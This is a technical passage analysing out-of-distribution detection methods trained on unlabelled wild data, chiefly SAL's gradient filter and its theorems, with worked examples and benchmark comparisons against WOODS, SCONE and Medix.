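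In the eighth step, SAL trains for 100 epochs and weights the detector's loss ten times as heavily as the classification loss. The detector's loss is a sigmoid, as in WOODS, but SAL has no constraints and so no multipliers to adjust.

### Scoring five gradients by hand

Suppose that the network has only two weights and that the reference gradient is (0.1, 0.2). Here are five invented wild inputs:

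| Input | Gradient | After subtraction | Projection on v | Score τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B (ID) | (0.5, −0.1) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| C (OOD) | (3.1, 4.2) | (3, 4) | 5 | 25 |
| D (OOD) | (−1.7, −2.2) | (−1.8, −2.4) | −3 | 9 |
| E (OOD) | (−1.5, 1.4) | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 | 0 |

The sum of squared projections is largest along v = (0.6, 0.8), where it is 34.25. Along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), it is 4.25. The projection of input C onto v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so its score is 5² = 25.

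If T is 1, the filter keeps C and D. D counts as unusual even though it points the opposite way from C, because the projection is squared. The filter misses E because E's gradient after subtraction is at right angles to v, even though it is four times as long as A's and B's.

The example shows the main risk of using a single direction. If the wild data contain several kinds of OOD input, the most common kind may determine v and the others may score low. Du and colleagues also tried averaging the scores over several singular vectors, which would give E a positive score. With Textures as the OOD data and CIFAR-100 as the ID data, this made the final detector slightly worse, raising its FPR95 from 5.73% with one vector to 6.28% with two and 7.78% with six. But Textures alone is a weak test of how averaging handles a mixture of OOD sources.

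### Confident mistakes produce small gradients

Does an OOD input always have a large gradient? For the last layer, this can be worked out exactly. The layer multiplies the features h by a set of weights w_k to produce the logit of class k. If c is the predicted class, the loss is −log p_c, and its gradient with respect to each set of weights is

(p_c − 1) × h for the predicted class, and p_k × h for any other class k

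The squared length of the whole gradient is therefore

‖h‖² × ((1 − p_c)² + the sum of p_k² over the other classes)

The other probabilities add up to 1 − p_c, so the sum of their squares is at most (1 − p_c)². The length of the gradient therefore lies between (1 − p_c)‖h‖ and about 1.41 × (1 − p_c)‖h‖. It shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain of its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

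| Logits | Probability of predicted class | Gradient length, in units of ‖h‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.82 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 0.081 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 0.0006 |

After training, the reference gradient should be close to zero, since training reduces the average loss until no small change to the weights lowers it much. The score τ then can't exceed the squared length of the input's own gradient. The SVHN house number that a classifier gave an MSP of 0.99 could score at most 0.0002‖h‖². An ID picture that could equally be a cat or a dog could score up to 0.5‖h‖², which is 2,500 times as much for features of the same length. The filter therefore shares part of MSP's weakness, because it can keep ambiguous ID inputs as outliers and miss OOD inputs that the network classifies confidently.

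The result doesn't depend on which layer SAL uses. Du and colleagues describe the layer as the penultimate one, but the gradient of any earlier layer comes from the same differences between the probabilities and the predicted label, which vanish as the network becomes certain.

Du and colleagues prove a related result in their appendix. For a loss with smoothness constant β, the squared length of a gradient is at most 2β times the loss. They use this to show that ID inputs get low scores, because a well-trained classifier has a low loss on them. They don't discuss OOD inputs that the network classifies confidently, but the same inequality applies to those, since their loss under the predicted label is also low.

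How many such inputs the filter misses depends on the threshold T. If the network classifies nearly all of the labelled images with confidence close to 1, T will be very small, and the score of an OOD image with an MSP of 0.99 may still exceed it. The direction v can also help by pointing away from the gradients of ambiguous ID images, which lowers their scores and allows a lower threshold.

One of the paper's simulations is hard to reconcile with this weakness. The ID data are three round clusters in two dimensions, and the outliers form a fourth cluster far to one side. At that distance, a classifier with the correct class probabilities would assign almost all the probability to the nearest class, whose logit would be about 80 higher than the next, so the gradients should be practically zero. Yet Du and colleagues report that the filter found the outliers with an error rate of only 6.4%.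 They don't specify the classifier or the loss for this simulation, so it is unclear why the filter worked.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems use the following quantities:

- n and m are the numbers of labelled and wild inputs.
- d is the number of weights in the classifier.
- R* is the optimal ID risk, the lowest average loss on the ID distribution that any setting of the weights can achieve.
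- β limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights change.
- M is the largest possible score.
- ζ is a lower limit on the discrepancy between the ID and wild data.

The discrepancy is the length of the difference between the average gradient on ID data and the average gradient on wild data, both computed with predicted labels. It must exceed ζ for every setting of the weights that classifies the ID data well, not only the one training produces.

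By the contamination model, the wild average is a mixture of the ID and OOD averages. The ID part cancels, which leaves

discrepancy = π × (length of the difference between the average ID and OOD gradients)

The discrepancy is therefore ten times smaller at π = 0.1 than for a wild set that contains only OOD inputs. It is also zero if the OOD gradients cancel out on average, however large they are.

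### Theorem 1: the filter's errors

The first theorem bounds two error rates. With probability at least 0.9, and for any T below 0.9M,

share of wild ID inputs kept ≤ 8βR*/T + a term of order (1/T) × (√(d/n) + √(d/((1 − π)m)))

share of OOD inputs missed ≤ δ(T) + a term of order √(d/(π²n)) + a term of order √(max(d, Δ²/π²)/(π²(1 − π)m))

δ(T) = max(0, 1 − Δ/π) / (1 − T/M), where Δ = 0.98η²ζ² − 8βR*

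Here η is any number between 0 and 1 for which (1 − η)²ζ² is larger than 8βR*. The theorem also requires n and m to be at least some multiple of d.

The proof has four steps:

1. The direction v maximises the average squared projection of the wild gradients. It must therefore do at least as well as the direction that joins the ID average to the wild average, where the average score is roughly ζ² or more.
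2. ID inputs have a low loss and therefore short gradients, so their average score is at most about 8βR*.
3. The OOD inputs have to supply the rest of the wild average. Since they make up only a fraction π of the wild data, their own average score is at least about Δ/π.
4. Markov's inequality turns these two averages into error rates. For example, if ID scores average 0.1 and can't be negative, at most a tenth of them can exceed 1.

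In their summary of the third step, Du and colleagues write that the average OOD score is at least a constant divided by π. ζ also shrinks with π, so this bound does not mean that rare outliers are easier to find. If D is the length of the difference between the average ID and OOD gradients, ζ is at most πD. When R* is close to zero, the guaranteed average is therefore at most about πD², which gets smaller as outliers become rarer.

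### Theorem 2 and a missing factor

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which δ(T), the main error, is small. If Δ is at least (1 − ε)π, then δ(T) is at most ε/(1 − T/M). If

ζ ≥ 2.011√(8βR*) + 1.011√π

then some choice of η makes δ(T) exactly zero. With enough data, the filter would then miss practically no OOD inputs.

Du and colleagues checked this condition with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Textures as the OOD data. They treated R* as zero, which leaves only 1.011√π on the right-hand side. The last row of the table gives the discrepancy that the contamination model predicts from the measured value at π = 1.

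| π | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured discrepancy | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.43 | 2.49 | 4.18 |
| Required | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| π × 4.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 2.09 | 4.18 |

The measured values easily meet the condition, but they fall much more slowly than the definition implies and would reach about 0.7 at π = 0, where the two distributions are identical. Sampling noise could cause this, or a difference between the classifier's training images and new images of the same classes. If the last row is closer to the truth, the condition only just holds at π = 0.1 and fails at π = 0.05.

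Setting R* to zero is also questionable. Du and colleagues cite theoretical work on networks with more weights than they need to fit their data. Such networks can reach a training loss near zero, but R* is an average loss over the whole ID distribution. The CIFAR-100 classifier gets about a quarter of new images wrong.

More seriously, the proof seems to drop a factor of M. Its last step divides each OOD score by M, so that the result lies between 0 and 1, but doesn't divide the average score by M. The formula therefore sets the main error to zero whenever the average OOD score is at least 1, however large individual scores can be.

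A small example shows why this can't be right. Suppose scores can be as high as 100, and 98 of 100 OOD inputs score 0 while the other two score 100. The average is 2, so the printed formula gives a main error of zero, but with T = 1 the filter misses 98 of the 100 inputs.

The same problem appears in the units. Multiplying the loss by ten makes every gradient ten times as long without changing which inputs rank highest. It also makes ζ ten times as large but leaves √π unchanged, so an operator could satisfy the condition just by rescaling the loss.

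With the missing factor restored, the main error is zero only once Δ reaches πM, which requires every OOD input to get the highest possible score. The step would be valid if M were at most 1, but the measured discrepancy of 4.18 implies an average OOD score of about 17 at π = 1. The bound on ID errors and the bounds on the two averages don't depend on this step.

### Theorem 3: the detector's error

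Theorem 3 covers the detector that SAL trains on the candidates. Its risk is its average loss on ID inputs plus its average loss on OOD inputs. With probability at least 0.89, this risk is at most the sum of

- the lowest risk that any detector of the same form can achieve,
- 3.5L × δ(T) / (1 − δ(T)), for the OOD inputs that the filter missed,
- 9(1 − π)LβR* / (π(1 − δ(T))T), for the ID inputs that it kept,
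- sampling terms that shrink as n and m grow.

L is the largest possible loss of the detector on one input. The third term contains (1 − π)/π, the number of ID inputs per OOD input in the wild data. This ratio is 1 at π = 0.5, 9 at π = 0.1 and 99 at π = 0.01, so the same filter error rate does more harm when outliers are rare.

The required sample sizes grow even faster. When Δ is larger than π, n has to grow in proportion to d/π² and m roughly in proportion to d/π⁴, so halving π requires about 16 times as much wild data. Like the WOODS guarantee, the theorem applies only to OOD inputs from the same distribution as those in the wild data.

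### What the theorems guarantee for a real network

The experiments used a WideResNet with about 2.2 million weights and 25,000 labelled images. The ratio d/n is about 88, so at π = 0.1 the term √(d/(π²n)) is about 94, before any constants. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 22 billion labelled images. Even if d counted only the 12,800 weights of the last layer, the term would be about 7.

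The network doesn't meet all the assumptions either. The theorems require a loss whose gradient changes smoothly with the weights. Du and colleagues justify this for smooth activation functions, but WideResNets use ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The theorems also assume that training finds the weights with the lowest possible loss.

The theory predicts some trends correctly. As π rises, the bound on ID errors grows, while the bound on missed OOD inputs first falls and then rises, and the measured errors follow the same pattern. The theory is therefore a reasonable explanation of how the filter behaves, but the detector's accuracy has to be tested by experiment, as with WOODS.

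### How many mistakes the filter makes

Du and colleagues measured the filter's errors with Textures as the OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and π = 0.1, the filter wrongly flagged 3.7% of the wild ID images as candidate outliers and missed 30% of the OOD images. At that π, a set of 10,000 wild images would contain 9,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images. The filter would flag about 333 ID images and 700 OOD images, so about a third of the candidate outliers would be ID images.

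The next table repeats the calculation for other mixing ratios. The last column is the FPR95 of the final detector on Textures.

| π | Wild ID kept (%) | OOD missed (%) | ID candidates per 10,000 | OOD candidates per 10,000 | ID share of candidates (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 37 | 295 | 315 | 48 | 5.77 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 30 | 333 | 700 | 32 | 5.73 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 22 | 360 | 1,560 | 19 | 5.71 |
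| 0.5 | 4.7 | 20 | 235 | 4,000 | 6 | 5.64 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 26 | 48 | 6,660 | 0.7 | 5.88 |

The filter is more accurate with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, where it selected 1.8% of the wild ID images as candidate outliers and missed 17% of the OOD images. At π = 0.1, that gives 162 ID and 830 OOD candidates. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the predicted labels, which are wrong more often on CIFAR-100.

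The share of ID images among the candidates ranges from nearly a half to less than one per cent, but the detector's FPR95 hardly changes. The definition of FPR95 may explain this. The ID images that the filter keeps have unusual gradients. At π = 0.1, they make up 3.7% of the ID data and 32% of the candidates, so training pushes the detector to reject them. FPR95 allows the detector to reject 5% of the ID data, which is enough to include all of them. An operator who has to accept 99% of ID inputs would probably see a larger effect.

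The second stage also makes up for most of the OOD images that the filter misses. SAL leaves these images out of training, so they don't count as ID. If they look like the textures that the filter caught, the detector can learn to reject them as well. The trained detector accepted only 5.73% of new Textures images, although the filter had missed 30% of the Textures images in the wild data.

The paper reports an ID error of 4.8% at π = 1.0, which is puzzling because the wild data then contain no ID images. The 3.7% error at π = 0.1 is also lower than expected. A network's predictions are usually more confident on its training images than on new ones, so more than 5% of new ID images should exceed a threshold that 95% of the training images fall below. It is better to set T on labelled images held out from training, as with the energy score.

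### Results when the OOD source stays the same

Du and colleagues followed the stationary set-up of WOODS. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and π = 0.1. The SAL figures are averages over ten runs. The last column gives results when SAL's filter is replaced with a different score, GradNorm.

| OOD set | WOODS-alt (%) | SAL (%) | SAL with GradNorm filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
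| Places365 | 29.58 | 3.53 | 62.07 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 0.07 | 0.02 | 5.16 |
| Textures | 9.12 | 5.73 | 50.39 |
| Average | 7.80 | 1.88 | 23.84 |
| Accuracy | 75.22 | 73.71 | 73.89 |

The paper labels the first column "WOODS", but every figure in it matches the WOODS-alt results of Katz-Samuels and colleagues. Plain WOODS averaged 11.53%. The paper therefore compares SAL with the stronger variant, which makes SAL's lead more impressive.

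With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the opposite happened. SAL's average FPR95 was 0.71%, compared with 3.77% for "WOODS". The 3.77% matches the result for plain WOODS, while WOODS-alt had reached 2.76%.

Places365 accounts for 88% of SAL's lead on CIFAR-100. On SVHN and both versions of LSUN, the two methods are nearly perfect. SAL also classifies ID images slightly less accurately. Du and colleagues attribute this to SAL being trained on only 25,000 labelled images, compared with 50,000 for the methods without wild data, but WOODS-alt was also fine-tuned on 25,000.

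The results at other mixing ratios, averaged here over the same five sets, favour SAL too:

| π | OE (%) | Energy fine-tuning (%) | "WOODS" (%) | SAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.6 | 21.4 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

At π = 0.9, nine out of ten wild images are OOD, so there is little to filter. SAL still had an FPR95 of 2.79% on Places365, compared with 11.34% for WOODS and 19.78% for OE. Part of SAL's advantage there therefore probably comes from how it trains the detector. Training the same detector on a perfectly sorted set of outliers would show how much, but the paper has no such experiment.

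The experiments don't test π below 0.05. If the filter had the same error rates at π = 0.01 as at 0.05, it would pick out 307 ID and 63 OOD images from 10,000, so 83% of the candidates would be ID. The real error rates would probably be worse, because v would depend even more on the ID images. If the wild data contained no OOD inputs, the filter would still return the ID images with the highest scores, and the detector would learn to reject images like them. Du and colleagues set aside π = 0 as straightforward, but an operator may not know that π is zero.

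SAL's results were weaker with a different network, a ResNet-18. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its average FPR95 was 5.13%, compared with 11.59% for WOODS and 22.12% for OE. On shrunk LSUN it did worse than WOODS, with an FPR95 of 4.87% compared with 2.95%.

### Which parts of SAL matter

SAL's performance depends heavily on the filter. GradNorm, a detection score from 2021, measures the length of the gradient of a loss that compares the softmax probabilities with a uniform distribution. Using it as the filter raised SAL's average FPR95 from 1.88% to 23.84%, which is worse than the 18.89% that OE reaches without any filter.

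GradNorm's gradient in the last layer is proportional to p_k − 1/K for each class k. It is zero when all classes are equally likely and largest for confident predictions, the reverse of SAL's gradient. Like SAL's score, it depends on how uncertain the model is between the known classes. SAL's main advantage is probably that it projects gradients onto a direction learned from the wild data, which GradNorm doesn't do. Comparing the two methods doesn't prove this, because they differ in the loss as well as the projection.

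Du and colleagues varied other parts of the method too. All the figures in this table are average FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and π = 0.1:

| Version | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| SAL | 1.88 |
| One direction v for all classes | 1.73 |
| Wild inputs below T added to the ID training data | 1.72 |
| Filter score used as the detector, no second stage | 33.58 |
| Random labels for the wild inputs | 57.39 |

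A single direction for all classes worked as well as one for each class, and it is simpler. Treating the wild inputs below T as extra ID data improved results only slightly on average and raised FPR95 on SVHN from 0.07% to 1.23%. At the filter error rates measured on Textures, about 3% of these extra inputs would be OOD, and the gain hardly seems worth the risk.

Without the second stage, the filter's score accepted a third of the OOD images. This was still better than any method that uses only ID data, the best of which, ASH, accepted 42.81%. On CIFAR-10, the score's average of 16.89% was slightly better than ASH's 17.03% but worse than the 10.30% of KNN+, a method based on distances between features. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because finding v requires a set of images that includes some OOD inputs.

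The gradient formula explains why random labels fail. If the network gives "cat" a probability near 1 but the random label is "truck", the gradient has a length of about 1.41‖h‖, close to the maximum. With a hundred classes, almost every random label is wrong, so ID images get long gradients too and the filter can't separate them from OOD images.

### New sources and similar classes

In the non-stationary test, CIFAR-10 was the ID data and 300K Random Images was the OOD part of the wild data, again with π = 0.1. The table shows FPR95 and AUROC on five sets that were not in the wild data.

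| OOD set | WOODS, FPR95 (%) | SAL, FPR95 (%) | WOODS, AUROC (%) | SAL, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 5.70 | 4.94 | 98.54 | 97.53 |
| Places365 | 19.14 | 14.76 | 95.74 | 96.25 |
| LSUN, cropped | 1.31 | 2.73 | 99.66 | 98.23 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 4.13 | 3.46 | 99.01 | 98.15 |
| Textures | 17.92 | 11.60 | 96.43 | 97.21 |
| Average | 9.64 | 7.50 | 97.88 | 97.47 |

SAL's lead in FPR95 shrank to about two points, and WOODS had the higher average AUROC. WOODS also kept more classification accuracy (94.74%, compared with 93.48% for SAL). On held-out pictures from 300K Random Images itself, SAL did clearly better, with an FPR95 of 10.20% compared with 19.82% for WOODS. SAL therefore seems better than WOODS at learning to detect the kinds of OOD input in the wild data, and about as good at generalizing to new kinds.

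The paper doesn't include the harder version of this test, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, in which WOODS accepted 54.3% of the OOD images. For CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues instead used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, as the OOD data. They put a cropped version in the wild data and tested on a shrunk version, then swapped the two. SAL's FPR95 was 43.11% on the shrunk pictures and 19.30% on the cropped ones. TSL, an earlier method that also learns from unlabelled data, had 57.52% and 29.48%. Since both versions come from the same collection, this mainly tests whether a detector still works when the image format changes. Even so, SAL's 43.11% on the shrunk pictures is far higher than the 1.88% in the main results.

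Near-OOD inputs are also harder for SAL, even when they come from the same source as those in the wild data:

| ID data | OOD data, wild and test | WOODS, FPR95 (%) | SAL, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 38.92 | 24.51 |
| First 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | Last 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 41.28 | 29.71 |

SAL improves on WOODS by more than ten points in both tests but still accepts between a quarter and a third of the OOD images. When unfamiliar inputs resemble the known classes, results are likely to be closer to these than to the near-zero rates for images of house numbers.

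## Later methods that learn from wild data

WOODS and SAL both assume that familiar wild inputs have the same distribution as the labelled data. SCONE, a 2023 successor to WOODS, drops this assumption. Medix, from 2025, keeps it but replaces SAL's filter.

### Familiar classes that look different: SCONE

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, treat wild data as a mixture of three distributions:

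P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) × P_in + π_c × P_covariate + π_s × P_semantic

For a classifier trained on street scenes in sunny weather, a car in the sun is in-distribution, a car in snow is covariate-shifted, and a deer is semantically shifted. The system should label the car in snow "car" but reject the deer.

WOODS minimises the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts. With three parts in the mixture, that share is

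(1 − π_c − π_s) × ID acceptance + π_c × acceptance of shifted inputs + π_s × FPR

In the main experiments of Bai and colleagues, π_c is 0.5 and π_s is 0.1. Rejecting every shifted input would lower the total by up to 50 points, while rejecting every OOD input would lower it by at most 10. The WOODS objective therefore favours rejecting snowy cars much more strongly than rejecting deer, and the constraints don't prevent this because they cover only the labelled data.

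The classifier also becomes less accurate, because raising the energy of a shifted image means lowering its logits, including the logit of the correct class. Bai and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits, with corrupted digits as the shifted data and pictures of clothing as the OOD data. After WOODS training, the network classified 97.88% of clean digits correctly but 88.10% of corrupted ones.

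### The energy margin

SCONE changes one of the WOODS constraints. WOODS requires at least 95% of labelled ID inputs to have energy below zero, and SCONE lowers that threshold to a negative margin η, such as −10. The term for wild inputs still uses zero as the boundary, so setting η to zero gives WOODS. SCONE also keeps the limit on the classification loss and the augmented Lagrangian training.

Suppose noise raises a picture's energy by 6. If the clean picture has an energy of −3, the noisy one has an energy of 3, which is on the OOD side of the boundary. If training has lowered the clean picture's energy to −12, the noisy one is at −6 and stays on the familiar side. On digits, the margin raised accuracy on corrupted images to 96.51% and hardly changed accuracy on clean ones.

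Bai and colleagues support the idea with a proposition for two classes. They set the two logits to f/2 and −f/2, so the sign of f decides the class. They assume that every shifted input lies within a distance δ of an ID input of the same class, measured in the network's features, and that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every ID input is classified correctly and has energy below η, and

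η < −log 2 − Lδ/2,

then the network also classifies every shifted input correctly and accepts it.

The proof uses the fact that the energy is at least −log 2 − |f|/2, so |f| exceeds Lδ whenever the energy is below η. Moving from the ID input to the shifted one changes f by at most Lδ, which is too little to change its sign. With L = 2 and δ = 3, for example, η has to be below about −3.7. An ID input with energy −4 has |f| of about 8, and a shifted input nearby still has |f| of at least about 2.

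The proposition doesn't show that the detector works. With logits of f/2 and −f/2, the energy is at most −log 2, so a detector with its boundary at zero accepts every input, including OOD inputs. The result also depends on L staying fixed. A network can lower its energies by multiplying f by ten, but this also multiplies L by ten and leaves every classification unchanged. The margin can help only if something else, such as weight decay, limits how steep f becomes.

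### What SCONE gains and what it costs

In their main experiments, Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and noisy CIFAR-10 images as the shifted data. The next table shows results with SVHN as the OOD data. The first row gives the results for WOODS.

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy images (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 |
| −1 | 55.55 | 94.88 | 2.56 |
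| −2 | 58.47 | 95.00 | 3.19 |
| −10 | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 |
| −20 | 84.57 | 94.81 | 19.04 |
| −50 | 84.56 | 94.83 | 19.24 |

A margin of −10 raises accuracy on noisy images by 31.9 points but makes the detector accept five times as many OOD images. Larger margins only make detection worse. Bai and colleagues reported no results for margins between −2 and −10, where nearly all of the change happens, so a better compromise may exist there.

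Most of SCONE's gain in accuracy over WOODS only recovers what WOODS lost. Before any training on wild data, the same classifier was right on 75.05% of the noisy images. Its accuracy was 22.3 points lower than this after training with WOODS and 9.6 points higher after training with SCONE.

The cost in detection appears on other OOD sets as well:

| OOD set | Energy score, no wild data, FPR95 (%) | WOODS, FPR95 (%) | SCONE, FPR95 (%) | WOODS, noisy accuracy (%) | SCONE, noisy accuracy (%) |
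|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 35.59 | 2.11 | 10.86 | 52.76 | 84.69 |
| LSUN, cropped | 8.26 | 1.80 | 10.23 | 76.90 | 84.58 |
| Places365 | 40.14 | 30.48 | 37.56 | 54.58 | 85.21 |

On cropped LSUN, SCONE detects OOD images slightly less well than the plain energy score, which needs no wild data. On Places365, SCONE is better by less than three points. The caption of the paper's main results table swaps the two mixing ratios, but the text and the other tables give π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1.

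OE and energy fine-tuning treat all wild images as outliers. Both had low FPR95 on SVHN (0.84% and 0.86%), but their classification accuracy on noisy images fell to 37.61% and 20.74%.

The amount of shifted data determines whether the margin is worth using. With SVHN as the OOD data and π_s at 0.1, Bai and colleagues found:

| π_c | WOODS, noisy accuracy (%) | SCONE, noisy accuracy (%) | WOODS, FPR95 (%) | SCONE, FPR95 (%) |
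|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.44 | 76.52 | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 73.65 | 78.27 | 1.47 | 10.61 |
| 0.2 | 65.55 | 80.70 | 2.19 | 9.97 |
| 0.5 | 52.76 | 84.69 | 2.11 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 52.84 | 86.18 | 1.80 | 13.68 |

When a tenth of the wild data is shifted, SCONE is 4.6 points more accurate than WOODS but accepts seven times as many OOD images. When half is shifted, the case for SCONE is much stronger. The trade-off also holds on larger images. With ImageNet-100 as the ID data and iNaturalist as the OOD data, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.46% to 65.34%, but it also raised FPR95 from 10.50% to 27.13%.

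These measures don't show how many shifted images the detector accepts, which an operator needs to know. Accuracy on noisy images is calculated over all of them, including any the detector would reject. For FPR95, Bai and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean test images pass. After training with a margin of −10, that threshold should be near −10 or lower, so the detector would reject a noisy image with an energy of −6. Moving the threshold back to zero would accept that image, but would also accept at least as many OOD images as the table shows. Plots suggest that SCONE brings the energies of noisy and clean images closer together, but an operator should measure the acceptance rate on both.

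### Semantically coherent OOD detection

"Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection" (2021) also addresses this difficulty, through a benchmark that counts a picture of a known class as ID even if it comes from a different dataset. Training uses labelled ID images and an unlabelled set that contains both known and unknown classes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) groups the images into clusters by optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. It uses energy to measure uncertainty, which affects the cost of assigning an image to a cluster. It also widens the gaps between clusters. Like SCONE, it relaxes the assumption that familiar wild images look like the training images. It relies on clusters to find the known classes in the mixture, whereas WOODS relies on a limit on ID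 rejection.

### Replacing SAL's filter with a median: Medix

Medix leaves SAL's second stage as it is and changes how the filter uses the gradients. Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *A Median Perspective on Unlabeled Data for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from an experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They took the median of the images' gradients separately for each weight and measured its distance from the average gradient of the labelled data. As they added SVHN pictures to the set, the distance grew steadily. Medix reverses the process by removing the images that seem to cause the distance:

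1. Compute the average gradient of the labelled ID data, and a gradient for each wild input with its predicted class as the label, as in SAL.
2. For each weight, take the median of the wild gradients. Measure the distance between this list of medians and the average ID gradient.
3. For each wild input, work out how much the distance would fall without it.
4. Move the k inputs with the largest falls to the set of candidate outliers.
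5. Repeat from the second step until the distance changes by less than a tolerance ε, or until a maximum number of rounds.
6. Train SAL's detector on the labelled data and the candidates.

The two filters behave very differently on the five invented gradients from the SAL example. With the reference gradient subtracted, these are A (0.3, 0.4), B (0.4, −0.3), C (3, 4), D (−1.8, −2.4) and E (−1.6, 1.2), where C, D and E are OOD. The median is 0.3 for the first coordinate and 0.4 for the second, so the point formed by the two medians is 0.50 from the reference.

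| Input removed | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New distance | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

With k = 1, Medix removes E, the outlier that SAL missed. No further removal brings the distance below 0.35, so Medix stops and misses C and D, the two outliers that SAL caught. C and D lie on opposite sides of the reference, so they balance each other in the median. They don't balance in SAL because it squares the projections.

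The size of a gradient also matters much less in Medix. Removing an input that lies above the median in some coordinate shifts that median by the same amount, however far above it the input lies. The fall in distance therefore depends on which side of each median the input lies. This protects the filter from a few extreme values, but a very unusual gradient counts no more than a slightly unusual one.

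Comparing a mean with a median only makes sense if the ID gradients are roughly symmetric. Otherwise the two differ even without any OOD data, and the filter removes ID images. For example, in the last layer of a ten-class network with positive features, the gradient for a class's weights is negative for images predicted as that class and positive for all the others. If the classes are equally common, nine images out of ten have a positive gradient, so the median is positive even when the mean is zero. Abbas and colleagues plotted the gradients for CIFAR and ImageNet and found them close to Gaussian, which suggests that the problem was mild in their experiments.

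Medix also lacks a practical advantage of SAL, which needs only labelled ID data to set its threshold. In Medix, k plays a similar role, and Abbas and colleagues chose it from 4,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 20,000 to maximise OOD performance, which requires known OOD images. On CIFAR-100 with SVHN, halving k from 20,000 to 10,000 raised FPR95 only from 0.16% to 0.68%, but SVHN is an easy set for all these methods. Filtering about 15,000 images took 75 to 91 minutes on an A100 GPU.

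### The Medix error bounds

The theorems describe an ideal filter, not the step-by-step procedure. This filter is given the number of wild inputs that are ID and, among all subsets of that size, keeps the one whose medians are closest to the average ID gradient. The theorems assume that gradient values are rarely far from their mean, and that the OOD gradients cluster around a single mean far from the ID mean.

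With enough data and well-separated gradients, the proofs give these limits:

share of ID inputs flagged ≤ π / (1 − π)

share of OOD inputs missed ≤ (1 − π) / (2π)

One printed version of the first theorem gives an ID limit half as large, but the appendix proof supports only the full limit. For comparison, a filter that flags the right number of inputs at random would, on average, flag a share π of the ID inputs and miss a share 1 − π of the OOD inputs.

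| π | ID flagged, limit (%) | ID flagged, random (%) | OOD missed, limit (%) | OOD missed, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 10 | 450 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 30 | 117 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 67 | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For every π up to 0.5, the guarantee is no better than random selection. The reason is clearest for the ID limit. If the filter keeps exactly as many inputs as there are ID inputs, each ID input it drops is replaced by an OOD input, so it can't drop more ID inputs than there are OOD inputs, whatever rule it uses. This argument doesn't depend on the median.

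The median does matter for the OOD limit. If typical OOD inputs made up more than half of the kept set, they would pull the medians towards their own mean, and the set would no longer be the closest one. But the argument still allows half of the kept set to be OOD. Also, with 12,800 weights, the term for atypical OOD gradients falls below 100% only if the two means are far apart, by more than about 4.5 standard deviations in a typical coordinate. The case for Medix therefore has to come from its experiments.

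### Medix against SAL

Abbas and colleagues followed the WOODS set-up with π = 0.5 and compared Medix with 20 other methods, but not with SAL. Du and colleagues had already published SAL's results for the same datasets, network and mixing ratio. The figures for OE, energy fine-tuning and WOODS are identical in the two papers, so the SAL results can be compared directly with those of Medix. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

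| OOD set | OE (%) | WOODS (%) | Medix (%) | SAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.86 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Places365 | 40.21 | 21.87 | 15.99 | 1.27 |
| LSUN, cropped | 4.13 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 1.25 | 1.24 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Textures | 22.86 | 9.95 | 8.02 | 5.64 |
| Average | 14.26 | 6.74 | 5.03 | 1.40 |

SAL has the lower FPR95 on all five sets, and Places365 accounts for 81% of its lead. The Medix average here is calculated from the individual results because the paper's printed average of 5.42% doesn't match them. Classification accuracy is almost the same, at 73.33% for Medix and 73.77% for SAL. Each group ran its own method, so small differences could be chance, but the gap on Places365 is probably too large for that. On this evidence, Medix improves on WOODS but not on SAL, whose filter it replaces.

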